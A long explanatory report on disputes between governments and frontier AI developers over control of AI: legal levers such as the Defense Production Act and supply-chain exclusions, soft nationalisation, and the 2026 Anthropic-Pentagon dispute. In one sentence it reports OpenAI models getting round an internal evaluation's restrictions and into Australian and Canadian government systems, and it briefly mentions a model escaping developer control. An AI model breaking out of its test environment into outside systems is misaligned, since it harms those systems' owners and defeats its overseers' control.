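# Conflicts between governments and frontier AI developers over control of powerful AI systems

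## What could governments and AI developers come into conflict over?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. There are only a handful, led in the United States by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot some months behind. Governments claim final authority over law, force and security in the countries where these companies work, but the companies decide from day to day what their models will do, who may use them and when to release a new one. Conflict begins when a government wants to change one of those decisions or make it itself.

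### What each side holds

The developer's central asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Developers worry about theft because weights take a great deal of time and money to produce but little of either to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The possible thieves it describes include hostile states, people who take a job under a false identity to get at company data, and employees pressured by outsiders, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

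A developer also has the research staff, unpublished methods and knowledge of what failed that it needs to train the next model. Most customers use the model over a network and never hold a copy, so the company can change the terms or end the service. The company is also the first to know what a new model can do, because its staff work with the model before anyone outside sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats that head start as a national-security problem, arguing that a company with privileged access to a highly advanced system could gather power without anyone outside detecting or restraining it.

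Governments and developers could also come into conflict over compute (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models), all of which is on some state's territory or crosses some state's border. A developer may have to rent much of its compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029. Anthropic's advanced chips come largely from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Political tension could interrupt that supply, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists electricity and water as also at risk.

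Governments can legislate, prosecute, buy or refuse to buy, restrict exports, grant or withhold building permits and grid connections, and, as a last resort, send armed officers. Some of their most useful powers require no new law. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus include investigations, selective enforcement of existing rules, bad treatment in public purchasing, and visa decisions that harm employees. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of, so the passage is better read as a list of what governments could do than as a forecast.

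A state can seize an AI developer's weights and buildings, but it cannot easily force researchers to do their best work, a limit it does not face when it seizes a mine or a railway. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes this point about China, where the government has far more leverage over private firms than Washington has. A laboratory that lost its best people after a takeover could fall behind even with priority access to state compute.

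### Owning a system and controlling it

Control over an AI system consists of separate powers to train it, use it, see inside it, release it, copy it and shut it down, and different parties can hold different powers. Public debate mostly uses the term "nationalisation", which means the transfer of a company or its assets into state ownership. That term is often wrong, because one party can own an AI system while another controls it.

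An executive order that President Trump issued in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government access to new models 30 days before release. The scheme gives the government no right to forbid a model. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) recommends a small, non-voting government shareholding, which would give the state a share of the profits but none of the six powers. An export order, by contrast, lets the state decide who may use the product without owning any part of the company.

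*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that state control over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, could grow through several mechanisms that stop short of literal nationalisation but have much the same effect in practice. In this process, usually called soft nationalisation, contracts, orders, security rules or shares gradually give the state more say over a company that stays in private hands.

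### Seven kinds of dispute

- *Permitted uses.* A government customer may want a model for military or police work that the developer forbids, as when Anthropic refused in early 2026 to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons and the Department of War (the Pentagon) declared it a supply-chain risk.
- *Release.* A developer may judge a model safe enough to sell while officials think it dangerous, which is roughly what happened in June 2026 when Anthropic withdrew two models after a US government order.
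- *Secrecy and security.* A rule that only citizens with a security clearance may work on a powerful model, for example, would protect its weights and cost the company many of its engineers.
- *Foreign access.* If Washington bars foreigners from an American model, the developer loses sales and other governments lose a tool that they may have come to need for defending power grids and hospitals, an exposure that *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) examines.
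- *Ownership and profits.* OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, and India's government may take a small one in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support, Kalash writes.
- *Pace.* Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would stop developers from using a new advanced model to help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, while Trump has warned that strict rules could slow the country down.
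- *Responsibility for harm.* In July 2026 OpenAI models got round the restrictions of an internal evaluation and into computer systems of the Australian and Canadian governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, and somebody has to bear the cost of such a break-in.

One event can involve several of these issues. The June order concerned release, security and foreign access, so the parties could also disagree about which of the three was in dispute.

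Conflict can also arise when a company wants the government to take more control than it has sought, as Anthropic has over the pace of AI development. In June 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. On 30 November, he asked that the government be able to block a model's training as well as its deployment when its abilities outrun its safeguards. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that his plan also leaves companies open to lawsuits even when they have obeyed the new rules.

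### Where interests meet and part

Governments have several reasons to want some control over powerful AI. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, who opposes state control, lists the reasons its advocates usually give: safety, security, protecting jobs, and sharing wealth. He objects that every major technological revolution produces the same demands. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a less familiar reason: if advanced AI changes who can exert force, a state may need central control over it to keep its monopoly on violence. Thierer's objection applies less to this reason, because printing presses and telephone networks did not threaten to give private companies military capabilities of their own.

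Developers want revenue, capital, staff and the freedom to release what they build. They also want things that only governments can provide or permit, such as power supplies, building permits, public contracts and access to foreign markets, which gives the two sides reason to cooperate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects the companies' submissions to American policymakers, in which they appear to seek this kind of cooperation. OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state laws could damage competitiveness and national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted federal agencies that could assess a powerful system quickly and pass on classified intelligence about threats.

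Both sides also want America to stay ahead of China, but they draw opposite conclusions from that goal. Amodei would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China because a longer lead would give American companies time to be careful. Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger that China will catch up.

The safety argument also serves AI companies' commercial interests. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the companies' fears are sincere, but that the companies are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Many of those competitors are Chinese and publish model weights that anyone can run. A September 2026 Mozilla report put their models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Restricting China's access to chips would hold such rivals back. Governments therefore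 have reason to want their own way of checking the companies' warnings, even though a commercial interest does not make those warnings false.

Governments and AI developers disagree most sharply over who has the final say on how AI systems are used. In a statement on its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic said it supported all lawful national-security uses apart from two exceptions, which to its knowledge had not affected a single government mission. If that is right, the exceptions had hardly hindered the military so far. The dispute was over whether a supplier may set exceptions at all, which matters to military planners because they have to consider future missions that the exceptions might affect.

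Cooperation can also create conflicts of interest. Kalash suggests that a company might find it cheaper to give the government a small stake than to face antitrust action or punitive regulation. A state that owned shares in a developer, bought its products and regulated it would then have a financial reason to be lenient. This could suit both parties at everyone else's expense.

### Neither side is a single actor

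"The government" and "the company" are shorthand for organizations whose parts can act differently. In June 2026 the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). Around the same time, the National Security Agency, which is part of that department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to press reports cited by The Cairo Review. The courts have split too. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation in September. Congress may also move away from the president, because large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

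In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi expects Anthropic's founders to largely run the company, through a special class of share, until enough of them have left for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to take over. The trust is meant to guard the company's public purpose, but in thezvi's reading the founders and employees can together overrule it. It is less clear whether outside investors favour caution. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, but they had fallen the week before.

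The Cairo Review concludes that control over release may come to involve cloud providers as well as developers and governments. Amazon, for example, both rents computers to Anthropic and competes with it. According to public reports, Amazon's cloud division alerted US officials to a way around the safeguards on one of the two models at issue in June.

### Why rising capability could sharpen the disputes

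Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written in June 2026, opens with the claim that within four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Outside evidence points the same way. The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain probably due to help from AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Well-specified tasks are the easier part of research, so the estimate does not show that all of a developer's work has doubled in speed.

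If the trend continues, the pressure toward conflict grows in several ways. A model that finds software flaws better than human experts is worth more to an intelligence agency, so the state loses more if the developer refuses to supply it. The same model is more dangerous in the wrong hands, which gives officials a stronger claim to decide on its release. The Cairo Review argues that a developer that withholds a model as too dangerous for the public has already conceded the main premise of state control, which is that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. As development speeds up, the gap between what developers know and what regulators have seen also widens, while laws take as long to pass as before.

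The companies' size also both strengthens and weakens their position against governments. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, more than in the first half of the year. A company that rich can afford years of litigation and is expensive to buy out. But it has also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, by thezvi's count. Those costs are largely fixed, while its income depends on how much customers use its models. An order that took its best models off the market for a few months would therefore hurt it far more than it would have hurt a small laboratory with few fixed costs.

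However, other developers can imitate a leading model at low cost. If freely available models do trail the best closed ones by about four months, whatever a government gains by controlling a single model soon loses much of its value, and so does whatever the developer gains by refusing. A dispute over one model may matter a great deal for a few months and very little a year later, unless the leading developers widen the gap again by using AI in their own research.

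## What legal powers could a government use to take control?

Congress has never passed a law for taking over an AI company. A president who wanted control of one would have to rely on laws Congress wrote for wartime factories, weapons exports and foreign spies, each of which covers only part of what control involves. Since 2023, American administrations have used or threatened to use several of these laws against AI developers.

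### Purchasing terms and reporting duties

A department that buys AI can set terms like any other large customer. General procurement law lets it do this without any finding of danger, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline the sale. According to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the Department of War insisted in early 2026 on terms allowing use for "all lawful purposes", arguing that a vendor who restricts lawful use inserts itself into the chain of command.

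How much such a demand achieves depends on the buyer's alternatives. By May 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight companies, including xAI and Google, on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The National Security Agency had less choice because it lacked enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run rival models, while Anthropic's Mythos ran on older ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cites a New York Times report that the agency and Anthropic were finalising a contract that omitted the "any lawful use" wording and barred processing Americans' data. The White House reportedly wanted to use the contract as a template for other companies.

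A government can also require developers to report what they are building. President Biden did this under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on defence supply that lets the president collect information from industry, by subpoena if necessary. His executive order of October 2023 required companies training the largest models to share their safety-test results, and *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) described the start of that reporting in January 2024. Critics doubted that a power to survey the industrial base could support permanent supervision of a technology. No court settled the question before President Trump revoked the order at the start of his second term.

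The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements, such as the pre-release access scheme of June 2026 and an industry accord in September. The vice president praised this approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Reporting, whether voluntary or mandatory, helps officials understand a system but gives them no power over its release or use.

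### Excluding a supplier

Two statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that it regards as a security risk. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the secretary can exclude a company from contracts for national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. The risk must be that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert the system. The secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress.

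The head of any federal agency can use the broader power in 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which dates from 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny, disrupt or spy on its use. The agency must make similar written findings and give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but if there is an urgent national-security interest, it can act first and give notice afterwards. The supplier then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which is the only court that can hear the challenge (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Cir. 2026).

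The split rulings on Anthropic concerned two differently worded statutes. A district court in California permanently blocked the § 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under § 4713. A legal analysis on Mondaq concludes that, after the D.C. Circuit's decision, a supplier can fall under § 4713 without hostile intent. Ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can count as manipulation if they might deny the government some function. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so § 4713 could in principle apply to all of them, although the court also relied on occasions when Claude had actually refused government tasks.

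Neither statute lets the government forbid a company's other business. A contractor may not use an excluded product in performing the contract concerned, but according to Mondaq it may generally keep using the product in unrelated commercial work. Microsoft's lawyers took a similar view in March. Lockheed Martin was more cautious and said it would look to other providers. Exclusion therefore pressures a developer through its customers, but it gives the government control only if the developer gives in. The government gets no copy of the model, and the excluding agency loses its own use of it.

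### Export controls and secrecy orders

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends a controlled technology abroad, for reasons of national security or foreign policy. The department can do this through a general rule or a letter to one company. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, although permanent residents are exempt. An export order might therefore require a developer to get a licence before some of its own foreign engineers could work on a model.

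The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May, shortly before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department reportedly applied export controls to two Anthropic models from 12 to 30 June 2026.

A company has fewer ways to challenge an export order in court than most other government decisions, because Congress exempted these controls from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies. The company would have to argue mainly that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The controls do not cover published information, which exempts openly released weights. They are also hard to apply to hosted models, because a foreign customer who queries a model never receives its weights or code, and the department has traditionally distinguished using software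 over a network from transferring it.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent Office can order an inventor not to disclose an invention if publishing it would harm national security. These secrecy orders normally last a year, but officials can renew them, and the inventor can claim compensation. They give the government limited power over AI developers because they depend on a patent application, and developers can keep their training methods as trade secrets instead of applying.

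The ordinary classification system has a similar gap, because officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Atomic secrecy law goes further, but a general-purpose model trained with private money is largely outside all three regimes. No secrecy order against a frontier developer is publicly known, but some may exist, because recipients are not allowed to discuss them.

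### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The DPA's main powers will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, but let it lapse in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) gives the December date. It is part of a stopgap budget bill that Trump signed on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). A few sections of the Act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). One of them protects a company from damages claims if it breaks other contracts to obey an order.

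Title I of the Act lets the president require a company to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. To issue a priority order, the president only has to deem the contract necessary or appropriate for national defence.

A stricter test requires the President to find that a material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious hardship in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents this test as a condition for any use of Title I of the Defense Production Act. The wording of the Defense Production Act applies the test only to control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so an order on behalf of one agency may not have to meet it.

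Whether the Act can force an AI company to sell depends on what the government orders. A company that can fill a priority order must normally accept it, and the Act covers services as well as goods. A developer that already sells access to a model would therefore struggle to refuse the Pentagon the same access. But Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. Developers of closed models do not normally sell copies of their weights, so they could use that exception to reject an order for a copy.

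The government ordinarily uses the Act to make a company sell to it first. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) gives examples including medical supplies in the COVID-19 pandemic and gas and electricity for Californian utilities during an energy crisis. In AI, this power may be best suited to obtaining computing capacity. An agency short of chips, as the National Security Agency reportedly was, could demand delivery ahead of commercial buyers or priority on machines in a private data centre.

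The government's case is much weaker if it wants to change a product or its terms of use. In February 2026, Pentagon officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. That could have meant removing the restrictions from the contract or making Anthropic change the model so that it no longer refused restricted uses. Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator told AP that no administration had used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service.

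The government could answer that the president decides which orders national defence requires, and that manufacturers have long built goods to military specifications. However, the Commerce Department's rules also let a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, and a usage policy that binds every customer appears to be such a term. A company that had already relaxed its policy for another agency would find this harder to argue. A court seems even less likely to uphold forced retraining, because the government would be ordering a different product from the one on sale. The Pentagon never tested the question. It chose supply-chain exclusion instead, which treats a product as a danger rather than as essential, as a priority order would.

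Threatening to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) may also help the government achieve aims that the Act does not cover. In November 2026 senior Pentagon officials reportedly discussed making Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, shift more production to military work unless its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* also reports that a Pentagon official denied any such conversation took place. The DPA does not explicitly let the president choose a company's executives, but an order that disrupts the company's production could still give him leverage over the people who do.

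Congress may narrow Title I. In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the Act until September 2031 and allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The change might restrain presidents less than it appears to, since they can declare national emergencies themselves.

### Emergency powers and taking property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions and freeze property after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The property or transaction must also involve a foreign interest. The Act could cover a developer's foreign investors and customers, but it would not cover a dispute between the Pentagon and a Californian company over American uses.

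The 1977 Act also exempts informational materials, and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok. The Act lets the president confiscate property, rather than just freeze it, only if the property is foreign and the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked. No administration is publicly known to have used the Act to control an American frontier developer. The closest attempts came in 2021 and 2023, when Trump and then Biden invoked it to seek records of foreigners who rent American cloud servers.

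To own a developer's weights and data centres, the government would have to buy them or take them. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", normally fair market value, when the government takes private property for public use. The government also needs legal authority for the taking, usually from a statute. Congress has authorised agencies to condemn land and buildings, and 28 U.S.C. § 1498 lets the government use a patented invention without permission, after which the owner can sue for payment. Neither power gives officials a copy of model weights, which a developer can protect as trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment.

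One surviving law, Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, lets the president take over a plant, with compensation, if its owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. It covers "articles or materials", and no court has decided whether those terms include a trained model or a service running on servers.

Compensation for a whole company could be enormous, though the government might not have to pay for any increase in price caused by its own demand. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court excluded such an increase from the value of a tugboat requisitioned in wartime. The parties would still have to value a business whose worth depends on models it has not yet built.

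Regulation that reduces a company's value seldom requires the government to pay compensation. In deciding whether it does, courts weigh the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. The Treasury would probably owe nothing for an order that kept a model off the market for a month, but could owe billions for taking a copy of it. A government therefore has a financial reason to control a model through regulation rather than take ownership of it.

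### Speech, due process and the steel seizure

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for its opinions, but officials may decline to buy on terms they dislike. Punishment is hard to distinguish from an ordinary purchasing decision when a company has publicly criticised the policy it refuses to serve, and the courts disagreed on this point in the Anthropic cases. Forcing a company to retrain its model could also raise a free-speech objection. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles, and it could argue that choosing those principles is a form of expression, like an editor's choice of articles. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's trained behaviour is its maker's speech.

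Due process requires the government to give notice and a fair chance to respond before it takes away liberty or property, or promptly afterwards in an emergency. These requirements can delay an official who has legal authority but will rarely stop one who follows them.

The greatest obstacle to a president acting without Congress is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947. The DPA then contained a power to requisition property, but the government admitted that it had not met its conditions and called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.

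Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has guided later courts. In his account, a president's power depends on what Congress has done, which gives three possibilities for an AI company:

- *Congress has authorised the action.* The president's power is then at its greatest. If Congress passed a law for requisitioning AI systems, a seizure under it would probably stand, provided that the government paid compensation and respected other constitutional rights.
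- *Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.* Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where much depends on circumstances. If a model had escaped its developer's control, for example, courts might tolerate an order to shut down its servers for a few days.
- *The action goes against the will of Congress.* The president's power is then at its lowest. A permanent seizure of a developer's weights and offices by executive order would probably belong here, because Congress let the DPA's requisition power expire in 1953 and has since offered narrower tools with conditions attached.

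Government lawyers would contest that last classification. They would argue that letting a power expire is different from forbidding it, and that nobody in Congress in 1953 was thinking about AI. They could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld a president's settlement of claims against Iran partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. But Congress has no similar history of accepting presidential seizures of technology companies, so the precedent would help them only a little.

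*Youngstown* might still protect an AI developer less well than it protected the steel companies. The government held the mills for about eight weeks while the case went through the courts, and then gave them back. A court could order officials to return a data centre and delete any copies of the weights, but the company would have trouble checking that no copies remained. Eight weeks is also a long time if rivals are only about four months behind. To avoid both problems, the company would need a judge to stop the seizure within hours.

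### Control through a series of levers

These legal limits bear on a 2024 argument by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis. Cheng and Katzke expected soft nationalisation, with officials using one policy measure after another. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had instead predicted that the US government would bring frontier AI into a single project like the wartime Manhattan Project.

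They reasoned that private American companies would be among the first to build AI with great military and economic importance, and that Washington has for decades put technological superiority first. It would therefore want more control as the systems improved. Full ownership would be a difficult way to get it, since several of the companies involved were worth over a trillion dollars, their AI laboratories were closely tied to their other businesses, and American politicians generally favour private competition. Cheng and Katzke expected officials to combine whatever levers met their security concerns and to treat total nationalisation as a last resort. They listed thirteen sets of levers in four groups:

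- *Management:* oversight of a laboratory's daily operations, direct management of them, and projects that integrate its research with government goals.
- *Operations:* limits on development, customers, deployment and the use of compute.
- *Security:* rules on personnel, research information, cybersecurity and the containment of deployed models.
- *Finance:* government shareholdings, and special treatment of profits or taxes.

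An early critic objected that this case against full nationalisation treats AI as a normal technology. The critic argued that if American leaders became very worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, they would find ways round the legal and economic difficulties and end up with nationalisation or something practically indistinguishable from it. Cheng and Katzke's side replied that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control, such as over cyber operations, weapons and Chinese access, and could leave most commercial uses alone. They added that officials would need several years to become as worried as AI researchers, and would use many of the levers of control in the meantime.

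The law helps explain why a government would first use measures short of a takeover. Officials can already use many of these, while a takeover by presidential order would probably fail in court. The law gives developers much less protection against a frightened Congress passing a new statute authorizing a takeover. The Defense Production Act (DPA), which originally included a requisition power, became law within eleven weeks of the start of the Korean War.

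The US government has used several of the thirteen levers since 2024. In July 2025 it awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, which tied them more closely to military work. Its export controls of June 2026 restricted both customers and deployment. The pre-release access scheme is a voluntary form of oversight. Government shareholdings have only been discussed. There is no public sign that the government has taken over a developer's daily management, capped its training runs or imposed a special tax on its profits.

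This record supports the prediction that the government would seek control without ownership, but control has not grown steadily. Trump repealed Biden's reporting duty, Commerce lifted its June controls after 18 days, and a court blocked one of the two supply-chain designations. Excluding Anthropic also fits the theory poorly, because it reduced the Pentagon's own access to a leading model. Cheng and Katzke assumed that officials would choose powers to meet security needs. The D.C. Circuit accepted security as the reason for the exclusion it reviewed, but the California court found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, a motive the theory leaves out.

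## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms?

Anthropic and the Department of War agree on most of what happened between them and disagree mainly about what it means. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the company's two lawsuits, set out the chronology in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

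American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, with a looser usage policy than the commercial product. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits, because it had no access to the model once it was running on military systems and could not see what users asked it. The Pentagon raised no security concern about the limits at the time, and it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

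### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Any concession to Anthropic would now be an exception to a published rule.

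Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft wording by email from December to early March. Amodei defended the surveillance exclusion mainly by arguing that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law protected Americans less than it used to. He defended the weapons exclusion by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough when a mistake could be so grave. A better model could remove the objection on weapons, but the objection on surveillance would last until the law changed. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

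Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not contest, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He said that unless Anthropic agreed to allow all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions.

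Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using the company's technology. Agencies such as the Department of War would have six months to phase it out, and he threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military, to stop renting computers to Anthropic.

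The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk analysis on Monday, 2 March. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and on 4 March Anthropic received notices under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said he thought they were "very close".

By then the president's order had taken effect across the government. The Treasury, the State Department and the federal personnel office stopped using Claude, and the nuclear regulator refused a request to authorise it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026.

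### What OpenAI accepted

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon for classified work, which allowed use for all lawful purposes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless said the agreement reflected two principles close to Anthropic's: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force. The contract wording OpenAI published limited autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already required human control. Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI said it had added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

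OpenAI also said it would run its models in the cloud, keep its own safety systems in place and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei called these measures "safety theater" in an internal memo of 27 February, which the news site The Information later published, and accused both parties of lying about them. He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the contract, so the memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI's safeguards can do. But he had identified the main difference between the companies' positions. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the government changed its policy or Congress changed the law, whereas OpenAI's weapons clause would follow such changes.

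If OpenAI's description of the deal is accurate, OpenAI runs the model itself, with its own filters, and so has more technical power to interrupt a military user than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. That is awkward for the government too, because the department accepted this arrangement from OpenAI, which had agreed to the department's clause.

The January memorandum required the same clause of other developers, but the full terms of most of the Pentagon's deals with companies such as Google and xAI are not public. Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagreed with the department's conduct and, in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

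The rivals' willingness to sign weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. It also weakened the argument for drastic action against Anthropic, since a buyer with several willing suppliers can decline to renew an unwilling one's contract.

### Who should set the terms?

The department's best argument is that a commander has to know before a combat operation whether a tool will work, and a supplier's restrictions make that uncertain. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed at a December 2025 meeting that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to a military planner it would sound like waiting for a company's permission during an attack.

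Contract wording also needs interpretation. Most people can agree that a drone choosing its own human targets is an autonomous weapon, but a system that intercepts incoming missiles faster than a person can react is harder to classify. If the supplier has a say in how to read the clause, it has a say in operations, even if it never intends to use it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses. A democratic version of the argument, which Hegseth put crudely in his post of 27 February, is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company.

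Anthropic's best argument is that it acted like an ordinary supplier. It knew better than the buyer how its product failed, it stated its limits openly, and the buyer had accepted them for about two years. The department could still buy from other companies. Anthropic also denied wanting any part in particular operations, and Amodei wrote in his statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

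The promise to use AI only lawfully gives less protection than it seems to, because the department's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and much of their reasoning on intelligence matters is secret. Anthropic wanted a fixed limit for that reason. But Anthropic's comparison of itself with an ordinary supplier also has a weakness, because Claude was already built into military systems, and the six-month phase-out suggests how hard it was to remove. A supplier's refusal of a new use can do more damage when its product takes months to replace than when the buyer can swap it in a week.

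The military has good reason to avoid depending on a supplier that limits its operations, and the company has good reason to refuse uses it considers unsafe. If they cannot agree, they can stop doing business, and Amodei had offered to help with that. Neither reason explains why the nuclear regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor should not use it for its accounts. The litigation was largely about the measures that went beyond ending the contract.

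### Judge Lin's ruling

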